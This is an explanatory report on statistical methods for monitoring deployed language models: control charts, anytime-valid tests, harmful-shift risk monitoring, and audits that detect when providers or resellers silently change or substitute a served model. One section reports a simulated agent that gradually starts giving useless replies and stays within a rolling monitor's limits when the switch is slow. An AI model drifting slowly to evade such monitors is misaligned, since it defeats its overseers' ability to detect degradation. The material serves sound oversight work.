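People often add rules to a three-sigma chart to make it more sensitive. The well-known rules published by the Western Electric Company in 1956 include an alarm for eight consecutive points on the same side of the baseline. In a stable system, eight days in a row below the baseline occur about once every 510 days. Adding that rule to the lower three-sigma limit shortens the average time between false alarms from 741 days to about 300, and each further rule shortens it more. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* therefore recommends cumulative sums or moving averages for detecting small shifts.

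Repeating an ordinary significance test is worse. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined a common way to check whether the model used as a judge has changed. The method compares the judge's scores with human scores over a rolling window and repeats a test at the 5% level whenever a new score arrives. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. In the streams where the judge did change, 16 of the 60 alarms came before the change.

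Li also tried the Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of the cumulative sum, after calibrating it on streams without a change. It kept false alarms within the intended limit but detected a real change of judge only 8% of the time. That change moved scores by only 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li prefers an e-process, a running measure of evidence that people can check at any time.

### Slow declines and rolling baselines

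Some monitors compare each score with the average of the past few weeks, so nobody has to reset the baseline by hand. Such a rolling baseline can hide a slow decline. If the success rate falls by 0.1 points a day for 100 days, the average of the previous 30 days is never more than about 1.6 points above the current rate. A three-sigma chart would take about a year on average to raise an alarm for a shift that small. A cumulative sum with a fixed baseline would usually raise one before the decline ended.

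In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested fixed and rolling baselines on simulated groups of AI agents that learned from one another. With a fixed baseline, the chart raised repeated alarms as the agents learned normally. A rolling baseline of 200 steps mostly avoided these alarms. The researchers then made one agent start giving useless replies to the others. The rolling chart clearly detected the change when the agent switched over within 10 steps, but mostly stayed within its limits when the switch took 800 steps, even though the other agents' accuracy fell steadily. They also prove that, for any rolling scheme of this kind, a change up to some maximum size can go undetected if it happens slowly enough.

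They conjecture that this trade-off applies to every monitor. It seems less severe for a pinned model version, which should not be learning between releases. A developer can keep a fixed baseline for each version and investigate any slow drift from it. If the tasks must change to reflect changes in the world, scores on a small, fixed set of tasks can be plotted on a second chart.

### Trials on language models

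Researchers have only recently begun to apply these methods to language models. Xie argues that deployed models need the kind of process control used in factories, with charts for accuracy and for properties such as refusals and hallucination rates. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes all three charts as tools for monitoring medical AI. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses the cumulative sum to detect the point within a single answer where a model starts making things up.

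Small samples often make drops hard to detect. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* simulated conversations in which accuracy started at 80% and then dropped. In a single 100-turn conversation, accuracy had to drop by about 50 points for the detectors to catch 80% of the drops within 33 turns. When 18 conversations were pooled, a drop of about 10 points was enough. Thresholds also transferred poorly between models. A cumulative sum that gave no false alarms in 12 stable conversations with GPT-4o mini gave three in 12 with Llama 3.

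He et al. report better results from a test that replayed recorded benchmark answers. In the test, a hosting company passed an accuracy check and later got worse. A program that rechecked the companies every 1,600 queries sent 38.6% of all queries to a company below the required accuracy. When the program also monitored the answers continuously, partly with a cumulative sum, that share fell to 0.5% or less.

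He and colleagues also ran their system for 36 hours on 12 live services. No service's quality collapsed in that time, so the run did not test whether the chart could detect a real regression. The system did raise false alarms, rejecting some sound services after very few coding tasks. They then raised the minimum sample from 12 answers to 20 and required a confidence interval to support each rejection.

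## Tests that can be checked at any time

Someone who watches a daily score usually wants to act as soon as it looks bad. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because its 5% false-alarm rate holds only if they look once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Control charts allow daily looks, but they limit only the average frequency of false alarms, so every chart gives one eventually. Anytime-valid tests give a stronger guarantee by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often people look and whenever they stop.

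### What happens when a 5% test runs every day

Suppose a developer knows an assistant's usual success rate. Each day, the developer adds the new results to all the earlier ones and tests at the 5% level whether the rate has changed. After two days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 8.3%. It is less than 10% because both tests include the first day's results, but it keeps rising with each daily test.

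| Number of daily tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 19.4% |
| 20 | 24.8% |
| 50 | 32.0% |
| 100 | 37.4% |

These figures are for normally distributed data and come from a 1969 paper by Peter Armitage and colleagues, as reported in Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003). If the developer tested each day's results separately, the chance would reach 99.4% after 100 days.

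The problem is well known from A/B tests, where a company shows randomly chosen visitors one of two versions of a web page and watches the results on a dashboard. Johari and colleagues (2017) found in *Peeking at A/B tests* that constant checking can multiply the false-alarm rate by five to ten with 10,000 samples. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) note in *Always Valid Inference* that anyone willing to wait indefinitely for a p-value below 0.05 is certain to get one.

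Medical researchers usually deal with this by planning their looks at the data in advance. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that ten looks give a total false-alarm rate of 5% if each uses a significance threshold of 1.07%. That works for a trial with a planned end, but a monitor may run for as long as the product exists.

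### Wald's test with two boundaries

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that can be checked after every result. Ludbrook writes that Wald could not publish it until after the war because the military used it to test munitions.

The sequential probability ratio test compares two specific hypotheses. Suppose an assistant's success rate has been 80% and the developer wants to detect a fall to 70%. A failure has a probability of 0.3 after the fall and 0.2 without it, so each failure makes a fall 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 times as likely relative to no fall. Each success multiplies this likelihood ratio by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. After s successes and f failures, the ratio is

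Λ = 0.875ˢ × 1.5ᶠ.

The developer concludes that the rate has fallen if Λ reaches an upper boundary A, and that it has not if Λ drops to a lower boundary B. Between the boundaries, the developer runs another task. Wald set

A = (1 − β) / α and B = β / (1 − α),

where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β is the acceptable chance of missing a real fall. With α at 5% and β at 20%, A is 16 and B is about 0.21.

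Every sequence of results that ends at the upper boundary is at least A times as probable after a fall as without one. Together, these sequences have probability 1 − β after a fall, so without a fall they have probability at most (1 − β)/A. Setting this limit to α gives the value of A, and the same reasoning gives B. In practice, the error rates differ slightly from α and β because the last result usually takes the ratio a little past the boundary.

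By Wald's formulas, the test needs an average of about 68 tasks if the rate has fallen to 70%, and about 52 if it is still 80%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates and known baseline needs 109. If the true rate is 75%, which matches neither hypothesis, Wald's test needs about 80 tasks on average, and about 38% of runs end with the conclusion that the rate has fallen.

The lower boundary is a nuisance for monitoring. A conclusion on Monday that nothing has changed is no reason to stop looking on Tuesday.

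### Betting against an unchanged system

If the developer removes the lower boundary, the likelihood ratio becomes an e-process, which is easiest to understand as a bettor's winnings. The bettor starts with $1 and bets on failures. After task t, the bettor's wealth is

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λ(xₜ − 0.2)),

where xₜ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The size of the bet, λ, can be anything from 0 to 5, since a larger bet could make the wealth negative. With λ at 0.625, a failure multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a success multiplies it by 0.875, exactly as in Wald's test.

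If the success rate is still 80%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the expected wealth stays at $1. Changing λ from task to task doesn't raise it, provided the bettor sets λ before seeing each result, because every value gives an average multiplier of 1. Quitting while ahead doesn't raise it either. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define an e-process as a process that is never negative and whose expected value, if nothing has changed, is at most 1 whatever rule people use to decide when to stop.

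By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the bettor will quit on reaching $20, and let q be the chance of ever getting there. The expected wealth is then at least 20q dollars, but it can't be more than the starting $1, so q is at most 5%. A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, even if it runs forever.

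Here is a made-up sequence of twelve tasks.

| Task | Result | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 0.88 |
| 2 | fail | 1.31 |
| 3 | fail | 1.97 |
| 4 | pass | 1.72 |
| 5 | fail | 2.58 |
| 6 | fail | 3.88 |
| 7 | fail | 5.81 |
| 8 | fail | 8.72 |
| 9 | pass | 7.63 |
| 10 | fail | 11.45 |
| 11 | fail | 17.17 |
| 12 | fail | 25.75 (alarm) |

Three failures in a row, which seemed significant with a p-value of 0.008, would raise a wealth of $1 only to $3.38.

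Tests of the method agree with the theory. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which nothing affected people's choices and checked the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary p-values gave false alarms far more than 5% of the time, while anytime-valid p-values did so less than 5% of the time. The e-process that Li recommends gave a false alarm in 3% of unchanged streams, compared with 75% for the repeated test.

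### How fast the evidence grows

A bettor who stakes nothing can't give a false alarm or detect a regression. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) explains that the speed of detection depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier, because the logarithm of the wealth is the sum of the logarithms of the multipliers. If the true success rate is 70%, this average is 0.3 × ln 1.5 + 0.7 × ln 0.875 = 0.028 per task. An alarm requires the logarithm of the wealth to reach ln 20, or about 3, which takes about 110 tasks on average.

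With the same bet, a fall to 60% takes about 40 tasks to detect. A fall to 75% takes about 2,500, because the bet is too large for that fall and losses on successes cancel nearly all the gains from failures. A bettor who expected 75% would halve λ and need about 410 tasks. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, prove that the likelihood ratio for the true alternative grows fastest on average, on a logarithmic scale. They use such ratios to stop AI agents' runs that are likely to fail. On one dataset, stopping runs early kept up to 90% of an agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

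The size of a regression is rarely known in advance, but the bettor can divide the starting dollar among several bets. If the bettor puts a third of it on each of three falls, to 75%, 70% and 60%, the right bet must grow three times as much to reach the same total. Detecting the fall to 75% then takes at most about 560 tasks on average. Johari and colleagues spread the bets over a continuous range of effect sizes. In their simulations, choosing a range ten times too wide or too narrow lengthened the tests by less than 10%.

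A monitor can also use fewer questions by choosing the most informative ones. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if the monitor picks some questions very rarely, the bets must be small to stay fair, which slows detection.

### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has the same weakness as an ordinary test. Each day's interval has a 95% chance of containing the true success rate, but the chance that all of them do is lower. A confidence sequence fixes this. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) defines it as a series of intervals that all contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α. The idea comes from the statistician Herbert Robbins and his colleagues.

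One way to build such a sequence is to run a separate betting game against every possible success rate. The odds in each game are set as if its rate were the true one, and the interval contains all the rates whose games have not yet reached $20. By Ville's inequality, the game against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20.

The intervals in a confidence sequence are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. After 500 tasks with a success rate of 80%, an ordinary interval extends 3.5 percentage points either side of the estimate. One of Robbins's confidence sequences, tuned for samples of about that size, extends 5.4 points. The wider interval remains valid even if a developer checks it every day and stops testing the first time it lies entirely below an acceptable level.

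### Uncertain baselines and bad days

The betting game above assumes that the developer knows the baseline exactly. If the assistant's normal success rate is really 78%, not 80%, the average multiplier is 1.0125, so the game favours the bettor. The chance of ever giving a false alarm then rises to about 17%. Betting against "at least 78%" instead of "at least 80%" would restore the guarantee but would slow detection. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) develops methods for the harder case where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown.

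Day-to-day changes in the success rate cause a similar problem. The guarantee requires the next task's chance of failure to be at most 20%, given everything so far. Suppose traffic on the provider's servers makes the success rate 85% on half of all days and 75% on the others. The average is still 80%, but failures cluster on the worse days, and the chance of ever giving a false alarm rises above 10%. Xie considers such dependence normal for language models, since users also adapt their prompts to earlier answers.

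When an old version is still available, a paired comparison solves both problems. The developer runs both versions on each task at about the same time and bets only on the flips, which are a fair bet regardless of the baseline or a bad day. A bettor who stakes 40% of current wealth on each flip being a new failure multiplies that wealth by 1.4 after a new failure and by 0.6 after a new pass. The earlier example of nine new failures and two new passes would leave the bettor with $7.44, below the $20 needed for an alarm, although McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.033. Even the best constant stake in hindsight would have left only $11.

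### Changes that come long after launch

A test that starts at launch reacts slowly to a later change. While the assistant's success rate stays at 80%, the bettor gradually loses money. After 1,000 tasks at that rate, or 20 days at 50 tasks a day, a typical bettor has about seven trillionths of a dollar left. If the success rate then falls to 70%, the bettor has to recover these losses first, and the alarm takes about 1,020 tasks instead of 110.

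Shin and colleagues solve this by restarting the evidence at every step. In their e-detector, a new bettor with $1 joins before each task, and the monitor adds up everyone's wealth. If L is the multiplier for the latest task, the total is

Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from M₀ = 0.

The monitor gives an alarm when the bettors' total wealth reaches 1/α dollars. If nothing has changed, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α tasks. By task n, the bettors have brought in n dollars, and because the bets are fair, their expected total wealth is also n dollars. Likewise, their expected total at the alarm equals the expected number of tasks so far. That total is at least 1/α, so the expected number of tasks is too.

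An alarm level of 5,000 limits false alarms to at most one every 5,000 tasks on average, or one every 100 days at 50 tasks a day. The e-detector then takes roughly 150 tasks to detect the fall to 70%, whenever the fall happens. Shin and colleagues also describe a version that uses the richest bettor's wealth instead of the total. This version corresponds to the cumulative sum chart. They recommend the total when the alarm level is 1/α, because it always reaches that level at least as early and has the same guarantee.

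E-detectors can be used without knowing the distribution of the scores. Shin and colleagues tested one on the points margins in eight seasons of Cleveland Cavaliers basketball games. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points, and looked for a rise in the average margin from −1 or less to more than +1. Set to average at least 1,000 games between false alarms, the e-detector signalled an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

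This guarantee is like a control chart's and is weaker than Ville's, because a long average time between false alarms still leaves a real chance of an early one. To limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm to 5%, new bettors must bring in less and less money, so that their stakes add up to at most $1. For example, one bettor could join each day, with a stake of 1/(d(d + 1)) dollars on day d, and the alarm would go off when the bettors' total money reached $20. Detecting the fall to 70% would then take about 320 tasks after 20 stable days and about 480 after 200 stable days. Shin and colleagues note that when the chance of ever giving a false alarm is limited, the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

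A guarantee on the average time between false alarms is more useful for a team that can investigate one in an hour. The stricter guarantee, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, suits an auditor who plans to accuse a provider in public, or a system that automatically reverts updates. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulated such a system with a 5% lifetime limit, and 2.5% of runs had a false alarm. But the limit assumes that the monitor's parameters are known in advance. In one scenario, a monitor that relied on A/B tests detected a real break in only 1.7% of runs.

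### Monitoring for harm with few labels

Many changes in a deployed system are harmless, and a test for any change would flag those too. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) proposed testing only whether a model's average loss, or risk, has increased by more than a tolerance the developer chooses. The loss can be any score with a known minimum and maximum, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

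Their method calculates an upper confidence bound U on the risk before deployment. After deployment, it uses a confidence sequence to maintain a lower bound Lₜ on the average risk so far, and it gives a warning when Lₜ exceeds U plus the tolerance. The two bounds share the error budget, so the chance of ever giving a false warning is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. The method allows the kinds of request to drift over time and the correct labels to arrive late.

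These guarantees make the method cautious. Suppose a model failed on 20% of 1,000 labelled tasks before deployment. With half of a 5% budget, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives a U of 24.3%. With a tolerance of 5 points, a warning requires confidence that the failure rate is above 29.3%, so even a rise to 30% would be extremely hard to detect. With 10,000 labelled tasks, U would be 21.4%. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend newer bounds that are tighter when the losses vary little.

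Averaging since deployment also dilutes late changes. If the failure rate is 20% for 1,000 tasks and then doubles, the average takes another 1,000 tasks to reach 30%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a separate test at each time point to detect such changes. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) presents another detector for harmful shifts, which detects larger rises in risk sooner.

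People often have to supply the labels, which is expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, therefore combine a few true labels with many predicted by another model. At each step, the estimated risk is

η × (predicted loss on unlabelled tasks) + (true loss on labelled tasks) − η × (predicted loss on labelled tasks),

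where each loss is an average and η controls how much the estimate relies on the predictions. Suppose η is 1 and the predicting model estimates that 25% of the unlabelled answers are wrong. On the labelled answers, it estimates 22% when the truth is 28%. The corrected estimate is 25 + 28 − 22 = 31%. The correction removes any systematic error on average, however poor the predictions are, provided the labelled tasks are a random sample of all tasks. The monitor can adjust η as it goes, using only past data.

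Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small question-answering model, with one true label and 15 unlabelled tasks per step. They gave the model harder questions from step 200, and its average risk passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only method at about step 530. Using GPT-4.1 for the predictions and adjusting η brought the new method's alarm forward to step 450. In a similar test on images, the new method raised an alarm at step 760 and the labels-only method at step 800, while a method that used no true labels never raised one.

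In the main test, the method saved only about 30 true labels and used some 7,500 predictions to do so. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays. If the predictions are poor, the method can be slower than using labels alone, because adding predictions widens the range of possible estimates. The researchers also introduced the harder questions themselves, and the model never changed. A risk monitor detects such a rise in difficulty just as it would detect a regression, so a developer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

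### Many models, tasks and user groups

A company that monitors five models on four kinds of task for five groups of users runs 100 tests. Unless it corrects for that number, it could easily get at least one false alarm.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 100 tests and a total rate of 5%, each test is allowed only 0.05%, so the alarm level rises from a wealth of 20 to 2,000. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, even if the tests are related. Johari and colleagues proved that the correction still works when people decide when to stop by looking at the results. However, detecting the fall to 70% then takes about 275 tasks instead of 110. The correction weakens a fixed-size test of 109 tasks even more, cutting its power from 80% to about 28%.

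A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest j for which the jth smallest is at most 5% × j/100, and raises an alarm for the tests with the j smallest p-values. For an e-process, 1 divided by the highest wealth so far serves as an anytime-valid p-value. Ten tests that have each reached a wealth of 200 would therefore all raise alarms, and reaching 200 takes about 190 tasks.

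Johari and colleagues found that this version can exceed its limit under some stopping rules, even when the tests are independent. A stricter version avoids this by dividing the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. Each of the ten tests would then need a wealth of about 1,040, which takes about 250 tasks, so most of the advantage over Bonferroni disappears.

If the company only wants to know whether anything has changed, it can average the wealth across all 100 tests. An average of e-processes is also an e-process, however closely related the tests are, so the alarm level stays at 20. Ten tests with a wealth of 200 each would trigger the alarm, but the company wouldn't know which of them reflected real regressions. It could also reduce the number of tests by monitoring the five models first and examining tasks and user groups only after an alarm.

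### The cost compared with a fixed-size test

For a fall from 80% to 70%, a fixed-size test needs 109 tasks to reach 80% power. The e-process tuned to the same fall needs a limit of about 160 tasks. It usually stops earlier if the fall is real, after about 90 tasks on average, but runs all 160 if nothing has changed.

Johari and colleagues made a similar comparison with more than 40,000 real A/B tests. They calculated how large each fixed-size test should have been if the company had known the true effect in advance. The sequential test was sometimes shorter, but it could take two to three times as many samples. When they assumed the company had misjudged the effect by 30% or 50%, the sequential test was typically much shorter.

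A fixed-size paired test is better for a developer who has to decide only once whether to adopt a new version and knows what size of regression matters. When the provider can change the system on any day, nobody can choose the right sample size in advance, so a test that can be checked at any time is usually worth the extra tasks it requires.

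## Detecting that the served model has changed

Detecting a five-point fall in a success rate takes hundreds of graded tasks. For much less money, an outsider can test whether an endpoint (one address at which one provider serves one model) still produces the same distribution of outputs. This test needs only outputs from two periods, without an answer key or a judge. If the distributions differ, something has changed, but the test doesn't show what changed or whether the answers got worse.

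Outsiders need such tests because providers announce few changes to models already in service. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine providers publish release notes, but that the notes mostly cover launches and prices. Only two providers explicitly flag changes relevant to safety.

### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a changed model as a two-sample test. The auditor sends each prompt several times to both a reference and the endpoint, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. The reference can be the model's published weights, which the auditor runs independently, or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

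Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so counting identical answers reveals little. Gao and colleagues instead measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by the number of positions at which they have the same token. They then calculate a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the endpoint's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

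Suppose a model answers a prompt "yes" or "no" equally often, so two of its answers agree 50% of the time. After a change, it answers "yes" 80% of the time, so two new answers agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An old and a new answer agree 50% of the time. The distance between the old and new answers is 0.50 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. Without a change, it would be zero on average. A permutation test, which shuffles the answers between the two samples, gives the p-value.

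Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and sampled ten short continuations per prompt. At the 5% significance level, the test's median power was 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. It had much less power to distinguish 16-bit versions of a model from 32-bit ones. It detected light fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, although the prompts had nothing to do with code. Training on one subject tends to shift a model's outputs on others, so a few prompts can reveal fine-tuning on an unrelated subject.

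In the summer of 2024, *Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?* tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies served Meta's Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of the published weights at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than $1. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its authors, co-founded that company. Because the tests compared endpoints with the published weights, they show that some hosts served something different from Meta's release, but not that any host changed its model after launch.

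### Tracking the log probabilities of one token

An answer shows which token the software drew but not how likely that token was. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. Chauvin and colleagues built a much cheaper test on them:

1. Send the prompt "x" N times in each of two periods, asking for a single token of output.
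2. List every token that appears in any response. If a response doesn't include one of them, use the lowest log probability in that response.
3. Average each token's log probability over each period. The test statistic S is the mean absolute difference between the two averages, taken over all the tokens.
4. Get the p-value from a permutation test that shuffles the responses between the periods.

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.6 and −2.3 in the first period, and −0.7, −1.3 and −2.4 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so S is 0.2. This is very strong evidence of a change if the averages normally move by about 0.01, but almost no evidence if they normally move by 0.5.

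The researchers created a benchmark, TinyChange, to measure how small a change the test can detect. They used it to make 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by fine-tuning the model, removing some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The changes ranged from tiny to drastic. The detection score below is the probability that a test gives a larger value for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

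| Method | Detection score | Smallest share of weights removed that it reliably detected | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | about 1 in 1,000, or less | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 1 in 16 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 1 in 2 | $146 |

The costs are for hourly sampling at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. $0.14 pays for one single-token request an hour, so a test with ten responses from each period uses 20 hours of data. The difference in cost is far more certain than the difference in overall detection, where the confidence intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap widely. TinyChange also contains no quantized models or altered system prompts, which are among the changes that users care about most.

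In their field study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour, comparing each endpoint's latest 24 responses with the previous 24. Besides the threshold of 12 standard deviations, they required S to be greater than 1.0. This second condition is strict, because a difference of 1.0 in a log probability means the probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The field study must therefore have missed many changes of the size the method can detect in the laboratory.

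It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial, because the tokens returned by the host Chutes changed while their probabilities stayed the same. This suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

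### Prompts with two tied answers

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. Of the 710 that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 (23%) did. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from text alone by using "border inputs", which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the answer.

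Suppose only two tokens matter and the first one's logit is higher by d. At temperature T, softmax gives the first token a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)). If the tokens are tied, d is 0 and the probability is 50% at any temperature. Now suppose a small update to the model raises d to 0.01.

| Temperature | Probability of the first token before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.25% |
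| 0.01 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

Detecting the update reliably would take hundreds of thousands of answers at a temperature of 1, but only a handful at 0.001. Low temperatures make the update harder to detect on an ordinary prompt, because if the first token already leads by 2, the software picks it practically every time both before and after. The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for tied prompts and falls to zero for all others. The result for tied prompts holds for almost every direction in which the weights could change.

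Exact ties between the most likely next tokens should almost never happen, but rounding creates them, and changes in the server's load tip near-ties either way. To find prompts that produce ties or near-ties, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. The auditor then picks five of these prompts and records 50 answers to each as a reference. Every later check sends each of the five prompts three more times.

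The simplest version of the test raises an alarm if a token appears in one set of answers but not in the other. Three new answers are too few for this on a single prompt, because if two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will be the same 25% of the time even when the model hasn't changed. This would happen on all five prompts at once in only about 1 in 1,000 checks. The version used in practice takes half the sum of the absolute differences in token frequencies for each prompt, then averages the results. If a prompt's answers used to split evenly between two tokens and now contain only one of them, the distance for that prompt is 0.5.

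On TinyChange versions of nine small models, the method reached a detection score of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model equality testing reached 0.88 for $67 a year, even after the researchers tuned it.

A field study searched 93 commercial endpoints for border inputs and checked 53 of the endpoints once a day for 23 days. It counted a change if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this rule. One of these changes matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which records that on 29 January the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger, entirely different one. Two more changes, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, involved a DeepSeek model that Together AI had replaced with a newer version a few days earlier, so those hosts may have made the same replacement. The Mistral redirection is the only one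 of the 45 suspected changes in the two field studies that a public record directly confirms.

### How often served models change

The first field study found 37 changes in a combined 42.8 years of tracking, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The second found eight in a combined 3.3 years or so, or 2.4 per endpoint per year. With so few events, the true rate in the second study could be from about 1 to 5. The second study also covered cheaper endpoints and used a more sensitive rule, so the two figures don't show that changes became more common.

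Fireworks AI had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in 6.9 years of combined tracking. If changes occur independently, the OpenAI result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, so a pinned version could change every two or three years.

There is some evidence that one of OpenAI's pinned versions changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) asked gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 to decide how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. The audit sent 5,400 requests in September 2025 and another 5,400 in September 2026, using identical prompts. It measured nine effects, such as how much more money went to founders with elite degrees. The overall pattern differed between the two years (p = 0.005), and the bonus for an elite degree shrank by about a fifth. A repeat five weeks after the second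 audit showed no detectable difference.

No single effect remained significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. The 2025 responses also have no record of which model produced them, and one repeat gives little evidence of how much results normally vary. Even if the change was real, the outputs can't show whether OpenAI altered the weights, the serving software or something else.

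### From a change to a regression

Gao and colleagues checked whether endpoints with a larger distance between them also differ more in quality. On a set of programming problems, the distance accounted for only 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps. Some pairs were far apart but almost equally accurate, often because both got nearly everything wrong in different ways. The distance also doesn't show which endpoint is better, so an improvement can trigger the same alarm as a regression.

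A new GPU kernel that adds numbers in a different order may introduce rounding differences that shift the log probabilities slightly but consistently. With enough samples, the permutation test will detect this shift, even though such differences barely affect how many problems a model solves. Chauvin and colleagues would count the alarm as correct because they set out to detect any systematic change in the outputs, but it is a false alarm for a user who wants to know whether the model got worse.

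One-token probes can also miss serious faults. The prompt "x" gives the model almost nothing to read, so it can't reveal a fault that appears only in long conversations. For example, if a provider started storing the model's cache of earlier text with fewer bits, long coding sessions could suffer while the probe, which hardly uses the cache, barely changed. A setting that makes the model end its answers sooner may leave the first token unchanged. The probe also goes straight to the API, so it can't detect changes to a chat app's system prompt or a coding agent's harness.

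A fault that affects only some servers is also hard to detect. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. With a fault that widespread, the average log probabilities across all servers shift by only 16% as much as those on the faulty servers. For the overall shift to exceed the first field study's threshold of 1.0, the average shift on the faulty servers would have to be more than 6.

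An alarm can therefore be strong evidence of a regression when there are other reasons to suspect one, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence against it. Suppose a week of complaints makes a developer 30% sure that a model has got worse. The probe detects 60% of regressions and has a 2% chance of raising an alarm in a week without a regression, which is about what 0.86 harmless changes a year would produce. An alarm that week would raise the probability of a regression from 30% to 93%, while the absence of an alarm would lower it only to 15%.

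### Checking a reseller's model

Many developers buy access through resellers, which can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. An auditor can check for this by comparing the reseller with the official endpoint instead of with its own past. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask each endpoint to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours, because every model has its own favourites. They use five such prompts and send each one 50 times. A chi-squared test compares the frequencies for each prompt with 1,000 stored answers from the official endpoint. The five p-values are then combined through

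T = average of tan(π(0.5 − pⱼ)), combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π.

With this formula, strong evidence from one prompt can produce a low combined p-value even when the other prompts provide little. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 possible substitutions of one model for another among 16 recent models, and the method clearly distinguished substituted endpoints from those serving the claimed model. For the four models they examined most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. But the test was also sensitive to harmless settings. When the researchers added instructions such as answering in lowercase, it rejected an unchanged DeepSeek model at least 99% of the time.

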